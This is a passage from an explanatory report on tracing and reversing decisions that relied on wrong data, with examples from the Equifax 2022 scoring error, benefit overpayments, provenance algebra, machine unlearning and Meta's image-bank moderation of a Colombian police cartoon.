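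*CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB changed its complaint portal in June 2026 because of what it called abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. The portal now reminds people to use the credit bureaus' dispute process first. The CFPB has also proposed making its consumer response team 40% smaller than it was at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 as suspected fraud. Some of the abuse is surely real, but a single bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns, so the figure may reflect that bureau's filters more than the complaints themselves. With this much noise, a cluster of complaints caused by one bad batch of data would be hard to spot.

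### The Equifax scoring error of 2022

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Scoring models use facts such as the age of a person's oldest account, and the server began to calculate some of them from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into live use. The fault lasted until 8 April.

Equifax said that the underlying credit reports were correct. If so, an applicant who checked their report would have found nothing to dispute, and the procedure that Ortiz used could not have exposed the error. But an audit that recalculated 50 randomly chosen scores could have exposed it. Equifax told Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, that the fault might have affected about 12% of scores (Fannie Mae, 2022). At that rate, a sample of 50 would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one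 wrong score.

Most of the changes were small. An unnamed industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) said fewer than 9% of the mortgage scores had moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Equifax announced in August that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB later reported, based on Equifax's analysis, that more than 600,000 people had lost at least 10 points and 139,000 had lost at least 25. The August figure was probably higher than 139,000 because it included scores that rose. A letter from Senator Warren's office mentions a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points.

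According to the same industry source, lenders first heard about the problem around 20 May, six weeks after Equifax had fixed it, and Equifax was not notifying consumers. On 1 June Fannie Mae reminded lenders of their duty to correct bad credit data. Three weeks later, Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) told them that they did not have to reassess the affected loans. A loan remained eligible even if the borrower's corrected score fell below the minimum. Fannie Mae used the corrected scores to recalculate its price adjustments but did not reopen approvals, which gave lenders certainty about mortgages they had already made. Its letter did not cover applicants whom lenders had refused, since they had no loan to reprice.

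Equifax advised anyone who thought the error had affected a credit decision to contact the lender. It expected that only a small number of people might have received a different decision, but a refused applicant had little way of knowing whether they were one of them. Equifax was much better placed to find out, because in 2022 it calculated what the affected scores would have been without the fault. Lenders could get corrected scores from Equifax. A lender could have compared each refused applicant's corrected score with its own cut-off and written to those who now passed, without waiting for applicants to ask.

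A class action followed in 2022. Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy requirement as not applying to credit scores, according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (2023). In September 2023 the judge dismissed a negligence claim but let the claim under the Act go ahead, Law360 reported. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers about 4 million people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). That is about $25 each before legal fees, but only those who file a claim will be paid.

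The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses Equifax's 2022 analysis to define the class. The class covers everyone whose reported score or underlying data was changed by the fault, including people whose scores were too high. The judge will hold the final hearing on 22 January 2027, according to *Equifax Credit Score Lawsuit*, a page by Gibbs Mura, one of the claimants' law firms. The analysis could have been used to send refused applications back to lenders in 2022, but it will instead be used to produce a mailing list for compensation more than four years later.

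Equifax made another coding error in March 2022, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. It fixed the code on 12 April but took until at least November to remove the duplicates. In the process, it found 10,000 more, created since January 2020. This is a good reason to look for errors beyond those caused by the fault that prompted the search.

### Telling everyone who received the bad data

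Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects or erases personal data at someone's request must tell each recipient of the data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person doesn't have to ask for this separately. If they ask who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them.

Under Article 19, Ortiz would not have to name the lender, and the six-month limit would not apply. A bureau might argue that notifying recipients would take disproportionate effort, but it sells its reports and presumably knows who bought them. That argument is more plausible from an organisation that never recorded who received its data.

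The European duty still has roughly the same limit as the American one, because it covers data and not the decisions people made with the data. Britain kept Article 19 in its own version of the GDPR, so Pell's case can serve as an example. Under Article 19, the benefits office might well receive the correct pay figure and update its database. But the council learned only that her housing benefit had ended on 14 July. That remains accurate until the office changes its decision, so the correction does not reach the council.

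A notice therefore has to ask the recipient to identify the decisions that used the wrong data, as well as correct the data. For Pell, the employer or the tax authority could send the benefits office a notice like this: "The pay figures under payroll reference 5521 from March onwards belonged to another employee. The correct figure is £870 a month. Please mark the old figures as wrong, list any decisions that used them, and reply by 15 March with what you have done." The sender should send it separately from the routine data feed, where the corrected figure went unnoticed in February, and give Pell a copy. The deadline lets the sender chase an office that doesn't answer. If the benefits office then changes its decision, it has to send the council a similar notice about the tax discount. The manager whose reference number the clerk swapped with Pell's needs one too, even if the error was in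 the manager's favour.

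## Finding the decisions that relied on the input

A notice like the one about payroll reference 5521 asks the benefits office to list the decisions that used the wrong figures. For Joan Pell the list is short. Her record links the false pay figures with her debt and with the end of her housing benefit, which in turn cost her the tax discount. If someone draws an arrow from each item to whatever came from it, the drawing is a *dependency graph*:

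```
false pay figures --> debt of £1,940
false pay figures --> end of housing benefit --> loss of tax discount
```

To search the graph, software starts at the discredited input and follows every arrow, listing each decision it reaches, until no arrows are left. It has to mark the items it has visited, or it would loop forever when two agencies use each other's decisions. The last arrow in Pell's graph is in the council's system, so the office's search stops at the decision to end her housing benefit, and the council has to continue from there.

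In medicine, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search for work that relied on 1,330 retracted trials. The researchers went through 82,398 citations and found 847 systematic reviews (which pool the results of many trials) that had used the retracted data in their calculations. They then recalculated 3,902 pooled results without that data. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them (95% interval 6.8% to 10.1%), and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for a result that pooled 10 trials as for one that pooled 20 or more. Reviews with distorted conclusions had contributed to 157 clinical guideline documents.

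Few of the citations mattered, and most of the results that did use bad data kept the same direction without it. An office should likewise expect to find many candidates and far fewer decisions that change. It shouldn't expect the people who made those decisions to search for them unprompted. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

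A search can also miss relevant decisions. Xu and colleagues tested one of their keyword filters on 2,846 papers that cite a well-known trial, and it found 98.8% of the systematic reviews among them. An office can test its own search in a similar way, using decisions it already knows used the input.

### Both needed, or either one enough

A dependency graph shows that a decision used an input, but not whether the decision needed it. In a hypothetical case, a tax authority has stopped child benefit for 1,000 families because it believes they have moved abroad. Its rule accepts either a travel record showing that the family left plus a foreign address on file, or an employer's report that the parent now works abroad. The authority then learns that its travel records, like HMRC's, show only that someone intended to travel.

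Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how a database can attach a small algebraic expression to each of its results. Multiplication means that the result needed both inputs, and addition means that either would have been enough. With *t* for the travel record, *a* for the foreign address and *e* for the employer's report, the decision to stop a family's benefit is

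D = t·a + e

Discrediting an input means setting it to zero. When t = 0, t·a is also zero, so D = t·a + e reduces to D = e, and a decision with an employer's report still has support. If there was no report, the expression was only t·a, so the decision no longer has any support.

| Grounds on record | Decisions | Expression | With t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel record and foreign address | 700 | t·a | 0 |
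| Both grounds | 200 | t·a + e | e |
| Employer's report | 100 | e | e |

A search of the graph would list 900 decisions. The expressions divide them into 700 that have lost all their recorded support and 200 that haven't, so staff know which files to open first. A zero doesn't mean that the family was entitled to the money, since some families in the 700 cases did move. A remaining *e* doesn't settle the other 200 cases either, because an official may have accepted an employer's vague report because the travel record seemed to confirm it. Whether the outcome could have been different is a separate legal test.

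The calculation also assumes that the two grounds are independent. Suppose employers had copied the dates in their reports from the authority's own travel data. Then *e* is a product, t·c, where *c* is the copied form. Setting *t* to zero now removes the support for all 1,000 decisions, including the 100 that seemed unrelated to travel. The database can compute this only if it also stores the derivation of *e*.

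If the employers' reports also prove false a few months later, staff have to set *e* to zero while keeping *t* at zero. If they set only *e* to zero, the 200 decisions with both grounds will still appear to be supported by t·a, so they will have passed both checks without any valid support.

A plain list of the inputs behind each decision can't distinguish these cases, though it would be simpler to keep. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results of the same query both used the records *r* and *s*. Their expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs, where 2r² means there are two ways to get the result using *r* twice. If *r* is untrustworthy, the first expression becomes zero and the second becomes 2s². A list would show "r, s" for both. The same researchers' conference slides list propagating deletions and applying trust conditions as purposes of the method. *A DBMS-independent approach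 for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes how to collect the expressions automatically from database systems by rewriting the queries.

### Software that withdraws conclusions

Artificial intelligence researchers faced a similar problem with programs that reason from assumptions and sometimes have to drop one. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described software that records the reasons for each conclusion. The software marks a conclusion "out" instead of "in" when it no longer has any valid reason, then applies the same test to the conclusions that depended on it.

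A later version, which de Kleer (1986) set out in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labels each conclusion with every set of assumptions that would support it. A child benefit decision with both grounds would have the label {t, a}, {e}. To check whether the decision still holds without the travel record, the software looks for a set that doesn't contain *t*. The label gives the same information as t·a + e, but it is convenient when inputs conflict and nobody yet knows which is false. Suppose a travel record suggests that a family left in March, while a school register lists the children as in class in April. The software can keep both records, show which decisions would lose their support if either were wrong, and leave unrelated decisions unchanged.

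Truth maintenance software can also restore a conclusion when its support returns, because it marks unsupported conclusions as unavailable rather than deleting them. A benefits office should want this, since corrections are sometimes wrong. But the office shouldn't let software cancel decisions the way it withdraws conclusions. Because a debt remains legally due until someone with the power to cancel it does so, the software should only mark the debt as unsupported and alert that person.

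Rules that depend on a record being absent need extra care. Green and colleagues' algebra has no subtraction, so removing an input can remove support for a result but never create it. Suppose the tax authority stops benefit when a family has left and there is *no record of a return*. A return record that arrives three weeks late undermines the decision, but a search for decisions that used that record won't find this one. One solution is to treat the check as an input *n*, "searched for a return journey on 9 July, found nothing", so that D = t·n. If the authority later learns of a return before 9 July, it sets *n* to zero and the decision appears on the list.

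Human judgement can't be written as an expression of its inputs. A caseworker who opened six documents and approved a debt may have relied on one of them or on none. The office can still use its access log to list every decision where the caseworker opened the false document. That list will include decisions where the caseworker ignored the document, and it will omit those where the caseworker only heard about it from a colleague.

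### Rerunning a score

Scores blend many inputs, so few of them are simply "needed" or "enough". *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains that if a database had to store a sum's total for every possible set of deletions, the number of totals could grow exponentially. Twenty inputs could give 2²⁰ totals, more than a million. The paper offers a more compact notation, but a lender with one known error needs only one of those totals and can get it by rerunning the calculation.

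Daniel Ortiz, whose credit report listed someone else's $3,100 debt, can serve as the example. Suppose the lender's model gave him 612 and the cut-off was 640. A rerun would go like this:

1. Load the version of the model that the lender used at the time, with the inputs as they stood that day, and check that the result is 612. If it isn't, an input or a setting is missing from the record. Xu and colleagues took the same precaution and reproduced each original result, to within about 0.01, before they removed the retracted trials.
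2. Delete the debt at its source and recompute everything that came from it, such as his total debt, his number of unpaid accounts and the time since his last missed payment.
3. Leave everything else alone, including the old cut-off and the salary he had then.
4. Compare the new score with the cut-off. If it is 655, his refusal goes on the list.

Setting an input to zero in step 2 may be the wrong correction. Zero is correct for a debt that never existed, but if a person's income is unknown, a model would treat a zero as extreme poverty.

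If the lender uses its current model, which is easier to find, a different result could be due to the new model instead of the corrected debt. A new model might accept Ortiz even with the false debt still on his file. This problem is called predictive multiplicity, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes as models of nearly equal accuracy making conflicting predictions about the same person. In medical AI, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small variations in training changed the predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

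*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk of reoffending could agree much more often than in the theoretical worst case. It recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. A lender that has deleted its old model could similarly run several comparable models on the corrected file and reconsider the refusal if any of them would accept the applicant.

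Storing the old version of a language model isn't enough, because its answers vary from run to run. The AI company Thinking Machines sent one request to a large model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, as msuiche reports in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. The number of requests a server handles together varies with demand, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore slightly changes the results.

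Differences in wording often don't matter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the results that the wider process uses differ. For a summary of Pell's file, that means checking whether it still mentions an overpayment. Chance affects close calls the most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible when the model gave a word a probability near 0 or 1, but significant when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8.

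A single rerun of a language model proves little because its output can vary between runs. The office can run the original file and the corrected file 100 times each. If the model recommends recovering money in 90 runs with the false pay figure and 30 without it, the figure clearly mattered. If the counts are 55 and 50, they are too close to show whether it mattered, and a person should read the file.

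### When the error is in the training data

Suppose a fraud model learned from 50,000 old cases, and investigators had wrongly labelled 2,000 of them as fraud. A dependency graph would list everyone the model ever scored, so the office needs a way to identify whose results the bad labels might have changed.

*Retraining* is the most direct way. The office corrects or removes the 2,000 labels, trains a new model and scores the old cases again. Because of predictive multiplicity, some results will flip by chance. To separate chance from the effect of the labels, the office can train perhaps twenty models with the bad labels and twenty without, and look for people whose results differ consistently between the two groups. Training the models in pairs that share the same random starting point and order of examples helps. *LoRIF* (2026) used this design on a small language model, and needed 2,550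 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 training examples separately. The office can remove its bad labels as one group, so it needs far fewer runs, and a fraud model that works on tables of claims is usually quick to train.

Retraining can only remove errors that somebody has found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is not a gold standard if other bad records remain in the data. If investigators mislabelled 5,000 cases and the office knows of only 2,000, the new model will repeat some of the old mistakes, so the comparison will miss some of the people those mistakes affected.

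*Influence estimates* try to predict what retraining would show without doing it. The usual formula for the influence of a training example *z* on a later case *q* is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L is how that error changes with small adjustments to the model's internal settings. If the same adjustments would reduce the error on both *z* and *q*, then learning from *z* probably affected the result for *q*. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the model's final settings, which determines how far those settings would move if *z* were missing. The office could add up the influence of the 2,000 bad labels on each past case and start with the cases with the largest totals.

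The accuracy of influence estimates varies widely. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence estimates picked out those sentences. With the largest of these models, up to 86% of the top ten picks were correct for one pattern ("there are few cars"), but only up to 30% for another ("the boy hurt himself"). For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26%, depending on the training text. A keyword search scored 100% on the "himself" pattern. Many of the wrong picks were related to the target, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

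The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite research showing that the formula can miss the combined effect of a group of examples, a serious weakness for an office with 2,000 bad labels. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Estimates for a small fraud model may be better, but an office should still use them only to decide which files to read first, and should not leave someone's file closed because its estimate is low.

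*Machine unlearning* adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Santana and Cordeiro (2026) tested it in *Forget or Fine-tune?* on models that had learned from wrong labels. On a collection of 310,009 food photographs, about 20% of them mislabelled, the best unlearning method reached 73.10% accuracy in 41 minutes, while full retraining reached 74.19% in 422 minutes. Each figure comes from a single run, and in their other experiments the best method depended on the kind of error.

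That saving is impressive if the goal is a better model from now on. It is much less useful for finding past victims, because average accuracy is a poor guide to individual cases. A model that is wrong about 26.90% of the photographs and one that is wrong about 25.81% could in principle disagree on more than half of them, if they make their mistakes on different photographs.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, ran an experiment closer to the office's problem. They trained simple models on every pairing of a set of colours with a set of shapes, then used each unlearning method to remove one pairing, such as a red circle, and keep the rest. A method passed for that pairing if a test recognised the deletion at least 90% of the time and gave a false alarm no more than 5% of the time after any other pairing was deleted.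 Retraining passed for every pairing. The best unlearning method passed for 97.92% of pairings when there were 16, 29.17% when there were 64, and 16.54% when there were 256. With longer training, 5 of 28 configurations passed for all 256.

Most of the failures came from damage to pairings the model should have kept. For two of the methods, early in training, pairings that shared the target's colour or shape made up 11.8% of the other pairings but caused more than three quarters of the false alarms. By analogy, unlearning one claimant's wrong fraud label could shift the scores of similar claimants whose records were correct.

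Checking that unlearning has worked is also difficult. Luo and colleagues found that a test which counted colours and shapes separately couldn't reliably detect the deletion of any pairing, even after full retraining, while a test that counted the pairings detected every deletion. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which unlearning looked successful from a model's output but the model often still differed internally from a retrained one. Repeated retraining is the best of the three approaches for deciding whose file to reopen, and it is worth the computation when people's income depends on the answer.

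### When the records are missing

All these methods need records, and many offices will have old decisions without any. Suppose a payroll company's software mixed up reference numbers for a year, and Pell's office has 20,000 decisions from that time with nothing on file to connect them to particular pay figures. Staff can pick 400 at random, get the true pay from the employers and compare it with what the office assumed. If 60 of the 400 relied on a wrong figure, the estimated share is 15%, with a 95% interval of

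0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.15 ± 0.035

or about 11.5% to 18.5%. Across the 20,000 decisions, that is roughly 2,300 to 3,700. To halve the width of the interval, staff would have to check four times as many files.

The sample has to be random. People who complain are more likely than others to have a wrong figure, so 400 complaint files would give too high an estimate. Files that staff can't resolve also make the estimate less certain. If staff could get the true pay for only 360 of the 400 and found 60 errors among them, the share of wrong figures in the full sample could be anywhere from 15%, if the other 40 were all correct, to 25%, if they were all wrong. Counting those 40 as correct would be a mistake, because an employer with chaotic payroll records is less likely to reply.

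The office needs to estimate how big the problem is before it chooses between reading every file and cancelling a whole group of decisions. The estimate leaves all but the 60 people found in the sample, about 2,900, unidentified, but the sample may help the office decide where to look. If 100 of the sampled files came from one quarter of the year and 48 of the 60 errors were among them, the office should find about 2,400 people by reading all 5,000 files from that quarter. Some 600 more would be scattered among the remaining 15,000 files, about one in 25.

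## Reversing moderation decisions copied from one wrong label

A social media platform that automatically removes copies of a banned image can find the decisions affected by a wrong label more easily than Joan Pell's benefits office can. Each removal happens because an image matches an entry in a database, so a log of the matches also lists the decisions that depended on that entry. Someone still has to act on the list, and in the best-documented case, which involved a cartoon about the Colombian police, nobody did until an outside body asked.

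### How one label removes many posts

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matches images against earlier moderation decisions. (Meta created the Board to review its moderation, and is bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts but not by its wider recommendations.) After human reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, software converts the image into a fingerprint, stores it in a *bank*, and compares other images with that bank. Each bank is a collection of fingerprints for one policy or part of one. Depending on the settings, a match can delete the post, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because reviewers have already cleared the image. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

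The fingerprints in Pell's record change if anyone alters the file. For images, platforms often use a *perceptual hash*, which changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The software counts the differences between two hashes and treats the images as the same if the count is within a set limit. A higher limit catches more edited copies, but also more pictures that only look similar. The hash ignores the caption, so an image produces the same match whether the post condemns or praises it.

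Meta says two reviewers must agree before it adds an image to its bank on dangerous organisations. If each reviewer wrongly condemned 2% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly condemn only 0.04%. But reviewers with the same training and gaps in local knowledge will often make the same mistake.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, amid protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's software matched the post to the bank and removed it. The post had three views and no complaints. When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to the one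 on incitement to violence. Meta later accepted that both reasons were wrong.

Other people had posted the same cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%), but the image stayed in the bank throughout. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post. When the Oversight Board took up the case a month later, nobody had re-examined the bank entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for doing so.

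Meta then restored the user's post and reversed all the remaining removals, along with the strikes and account limits that came with them. The user was presumably one of the five whose appeals had failed. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the number, because Meta considered it an inaccurate guide to the quality of its matching systems.

The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images that attract many successful appeals, limit the time it takes to remove a wrong entry, and publish the error rate of its banks for each policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that some teams already used or planned to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses matching after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is also reasonably high. For some established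 banks, staff picked out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible review. Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one bank could mislead because a later stage of moderation may fix an earlier error. In the cartoon case, the later stage corrected the decisions on 210 posts but left the wrong entry in the bank.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described a stronger safeguard and declared the recommendation on time limits complete. When a banked item gets an unusually high number of matches, the system pauses enforcement so that staff can review it. If they don't review it within a target time, the pause becomes permanent. Previously, a harmless image stayed banned if staff ignored the alert. But a wrong label on an image that only a few hundred people share may never produce enough matches to cause a pause. Meta's description covers only future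 matches and doesn't mention restoring posts the system had already removed. Meta gave the detailed guidance to the Board in confidence, so outsiders can't check the target time or how often staff meet it.

### Undoing the copies

A full reversal has six steps:

1. Correct the label. A reviewer should check the image against every rule, or the platform may replace one wrong reason with another, as Meta did in the Colombian user's appeal.
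2. Clear the bank. Staff delete the fingerprint, along with any near-copies, and add it to a list of images to ignore. If they restore posts before doing this, the software may remove them again.
3. Restore the copies. The platform lists every post that the entry removed, whether or not the user appealed, and keeps down only those that broke another rule.
4. Lift the penalties that followed from the removals.
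5. Notify each user that the removal was a mistake and that any strike has gone. This includes users whose appeals the platform rejected.
6. Tell other platforms that received the fingerprint.

A platform can restore a removed post only if it still has it. After a case about British drill music, the Oversight Board asked Meta to preserve content and accounts that it had penalised over material the Board was investigating, so that a later ruling could apply to them. The Board's recommendation tracker lists progress on this request. A platform should preserve removed posts in the same way whenever it pauses a bank entry.

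Lifting the penalties caused by a wrong label means removing both the strike it produced and any later strikes that depended on it. In an invented case, a platform suspends accounts at three strikes and closes them at five. Marta Ruiz, a baker, has two deserved strikes when a wrongly banked image gives her a third. Suspended, she opens a second account to reach her customers. The platform gives her two more strikes for evading the suspension and closes both accounts. Subtracting only the wrong strike would leave her with four, but she should have two, because without the wrong label she would have had no suspension to evade. To find such cases, the platform has to replay the account's history without the discredited input, much as a lender reruns a credit score.

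The last step is difficult because the other platform may have only the fingerprint. Meta takes part in a shared database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group. CDT (2022), a digital rights organisation, told the Board that it was unclear whether Meta's own bank included the forum's fingerprints. A useful correction notice would include the fingerprint, the original label, the reason the label was wrong, and a request that each recipient review its own removals. Recipients would still apply their own rules, so an image that Facebook allows might rightly stay banned elsewhere.

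### Wrongful removals and bans in 2025 and 2026

A software fault can have the same effect as a wrong label. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. The report doesn't state the dates, the number of posts, or whether Meta restored them.

In September 2026 Meta restored the suspended Instagram accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*). A month later it suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, writes that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. A wrong label or a badly trained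 model could produce the same pattern unintentionally. Without an explanation from Meta, outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether the same fault closed other accounts whose suspensions went unreported.

InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes bans on an English-teaching page with nearly a million followers and on JuneteenthNY, a project with more than 500,000. Meta identified no offending post in either case and rejected the appeals. The company had promised in March that people would have the final say on appeals, but Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

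The Board issued its first ruling on account bans on 4 June 2026, in a case about permanently disabling accounts that target public figures. It called for a fair appeals process and clear information, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) quotes the Board's "due process concerns".

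### Challenging a removal in the European Union

Users in the EU have firmer rights under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons, which Brandes explains must give the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory. It must also give the facts relied on, whether the platform used automated means, which rule the content broke and why, and how to seek redress. Many of the public statements that Brandes examined did not explain why the content broke the rule.

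Article 20 then lets the user complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after learning of the decision. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. It must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This limit doesn't cover the original removal, so the platform can still use a bank to delete posts without human involvement. Software can also sort complaints and suggest answers, which staff could approve hurriedly, as Pell's caseworker did. Meta can set its banks to show guidance to reviewers, which might encourage them to repeat the original mistake. In the cartoon case, though, reviewers rejected the bank's label in 98% of appeals.

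The Board had recommended that humans review appeals of automated removals for adult nudity. According to the Board's tracker, Meta declined after studying whether this was feasible.

A user still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, such as User Rights in Berlin. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform usually bears the cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result, and the user can still go to court. According to InternetUA, the German regulator that enforces the Act received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings. The most common complaints were about restrictions on accounts and services without proper reasons.

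These complaint routes deal with one decision at a time. Article 20 requires the platform to reverse the decision in the complaint, but not to look for other posts removed because of the same bank entry. A platform could uphold 210 complaints about a cartoon, comply with Article 20 each time, and keep removing the cartoon. If each statement of reasons included the number of the bank entry, the platform and the dispute bodies could at least see that the complaints had a common cause.

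### What the figures measure

TikTok removed 204.5 million videos between July and September 2025, about 0.7% of uploads, and automated systems took down 186.6 million of them. According to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, TikTok later reinstated 8.95 million, which is 4.4% of the removals.

Meta instead publishes precision, which *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content Meta acted on that really did break the rules. Meta estimates this share from samples. Near the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Social Media Today quotes figures of above 90% and above 87%, respectively, for the third quarter of 2025. The 2026 estimates imply that about 9% of Meta's actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong.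 These error rates aren't directly comparable with TikTok's 4.4%, which counts only the removals that TikTok reversed.

The success rate of appeals can differ widely from the error rate of removals. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 9,000 of them wrongly, which is an error rate of 9%. If 30% of the wrongly removed users appeal, and 2% of the other 91,000 do too, the platform receives 2,700 valid appeals and 1,820 invalid ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, about 60% of appeals succeed, but only 2.7% of the removed posts are restored and 6,300 harmless posts stay down.

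Appeal success rates can also understate how many removals were wrong. Users won 98% of the appeals about the Colombian cartoon, but Meta eventually reversed every removal of it. Meta warns against basing enforcement on past reversal rates alone, since those rates leave out decisions made under special exceptions.

Auditors can measure a platform's overall error rate accurately and still miss a bad bank entry. If one entry causes 5,000 of a platform's 10 million removals, a random sample of 1,000 removals has only a 39% chance of including any of them. Auditors are much more likely to find the entry if they sample the bank directly, starting with the entries that remove the most posts.

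### Speed, volume and the risk of restoring too much

TikTok removes about 2.2 million videos a day. Having a person review each one for a minute would take 37,000 hours a day. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports to the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, and over 2 million of them concerned shared or re-shared photos and videos of abuse. A fingerprint can stop another copy from spreading without anyone looking at it. Meta refuses appeals in cases with extreme safety concerns, so appeals can't reveal mistakes in those cases.

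Restoring posts in bulk can spread a mistake as widely as removing them did. If a reviewer wrongly clears a terrorist recruitment video, the software could restore every old copy, and the ignore list could protect new ones from removal. Clearing an entry should therefore require at least as many reviewers as adding it, and the platform should check a sample of the captions before it restores thousands of posts.

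Whether a platform should pause removals by default during a review depends on the bank. A pause makes sense for political cartoons, because leaving a nasty drawing up for a few more hours does little damage. For images of child abuse, the platform should keep blocking and speed up the review. Meta doesn't mention such a distinction in its description of its automatic pause, and people who want a banned video to spread could try to trigger the pause by uploading it thousands of times. Reviewing one bank entry takes a few minutes no matter how many posts it has removed, so even a platform that can't check every removal can promptly recheck the entries that cause the most removals.

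## Stopping the harm while cases are checked

When Meta pauses a doubtful entry in an image bank, the usual cost is that an unpleasant picture stays up a little longer. Joan Pell's benefits office has more to consider, because its decision goes on affecting her every month. In February, when the corrected pay figure arrives, she is still repaying £60 a month and still going without her £485 of housing benefit. Suppose the office needs two months to recalculate her case and look for others like it. In the meantime it has four choices, which it can combine:

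| Choice | Effect on Pell over two months | Who loses if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new decisions that use the input | None, since her decision already exists | People waiting for a decision, or the office if the input was right |
| Freeze enforcement | She keeps £120 | The office, which collects £120 late |
| Restore payment provisionally | She receives £970 | The office, if she wasn't entitled and can't repay |
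| Leave the effects in place | None | Pell, who is £1,090 short |

Stopping new decisions does the least harm when those decisions would take something away from people. If the office holds back its overpayment letters for two months, the main effect is that valid letters go out late. If it also stops approving new claims, people with no other income have to wait for their first payment. The office should therefore stop only letters like Pell's, or only decisions that use her employer's figures.

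Freezing enforcement is nearly as cheap, so a reasonable doubt about the input should be enough to justify it. It is hard to make the freeze cover every way the office collects money, including deductions from other benefits and outside debt collectors. Australia's freeze on recovering Robodebt debts, for example, was incomplete.

Provisional payment needs more thought, because the office may never get the money back. Let *p* be the chance that Pell is entitled, *H* the harm that waiting would do her if she is, and *L* the money the office would lose for good if she isn't. The office should pay if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

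p > L / (L + H)

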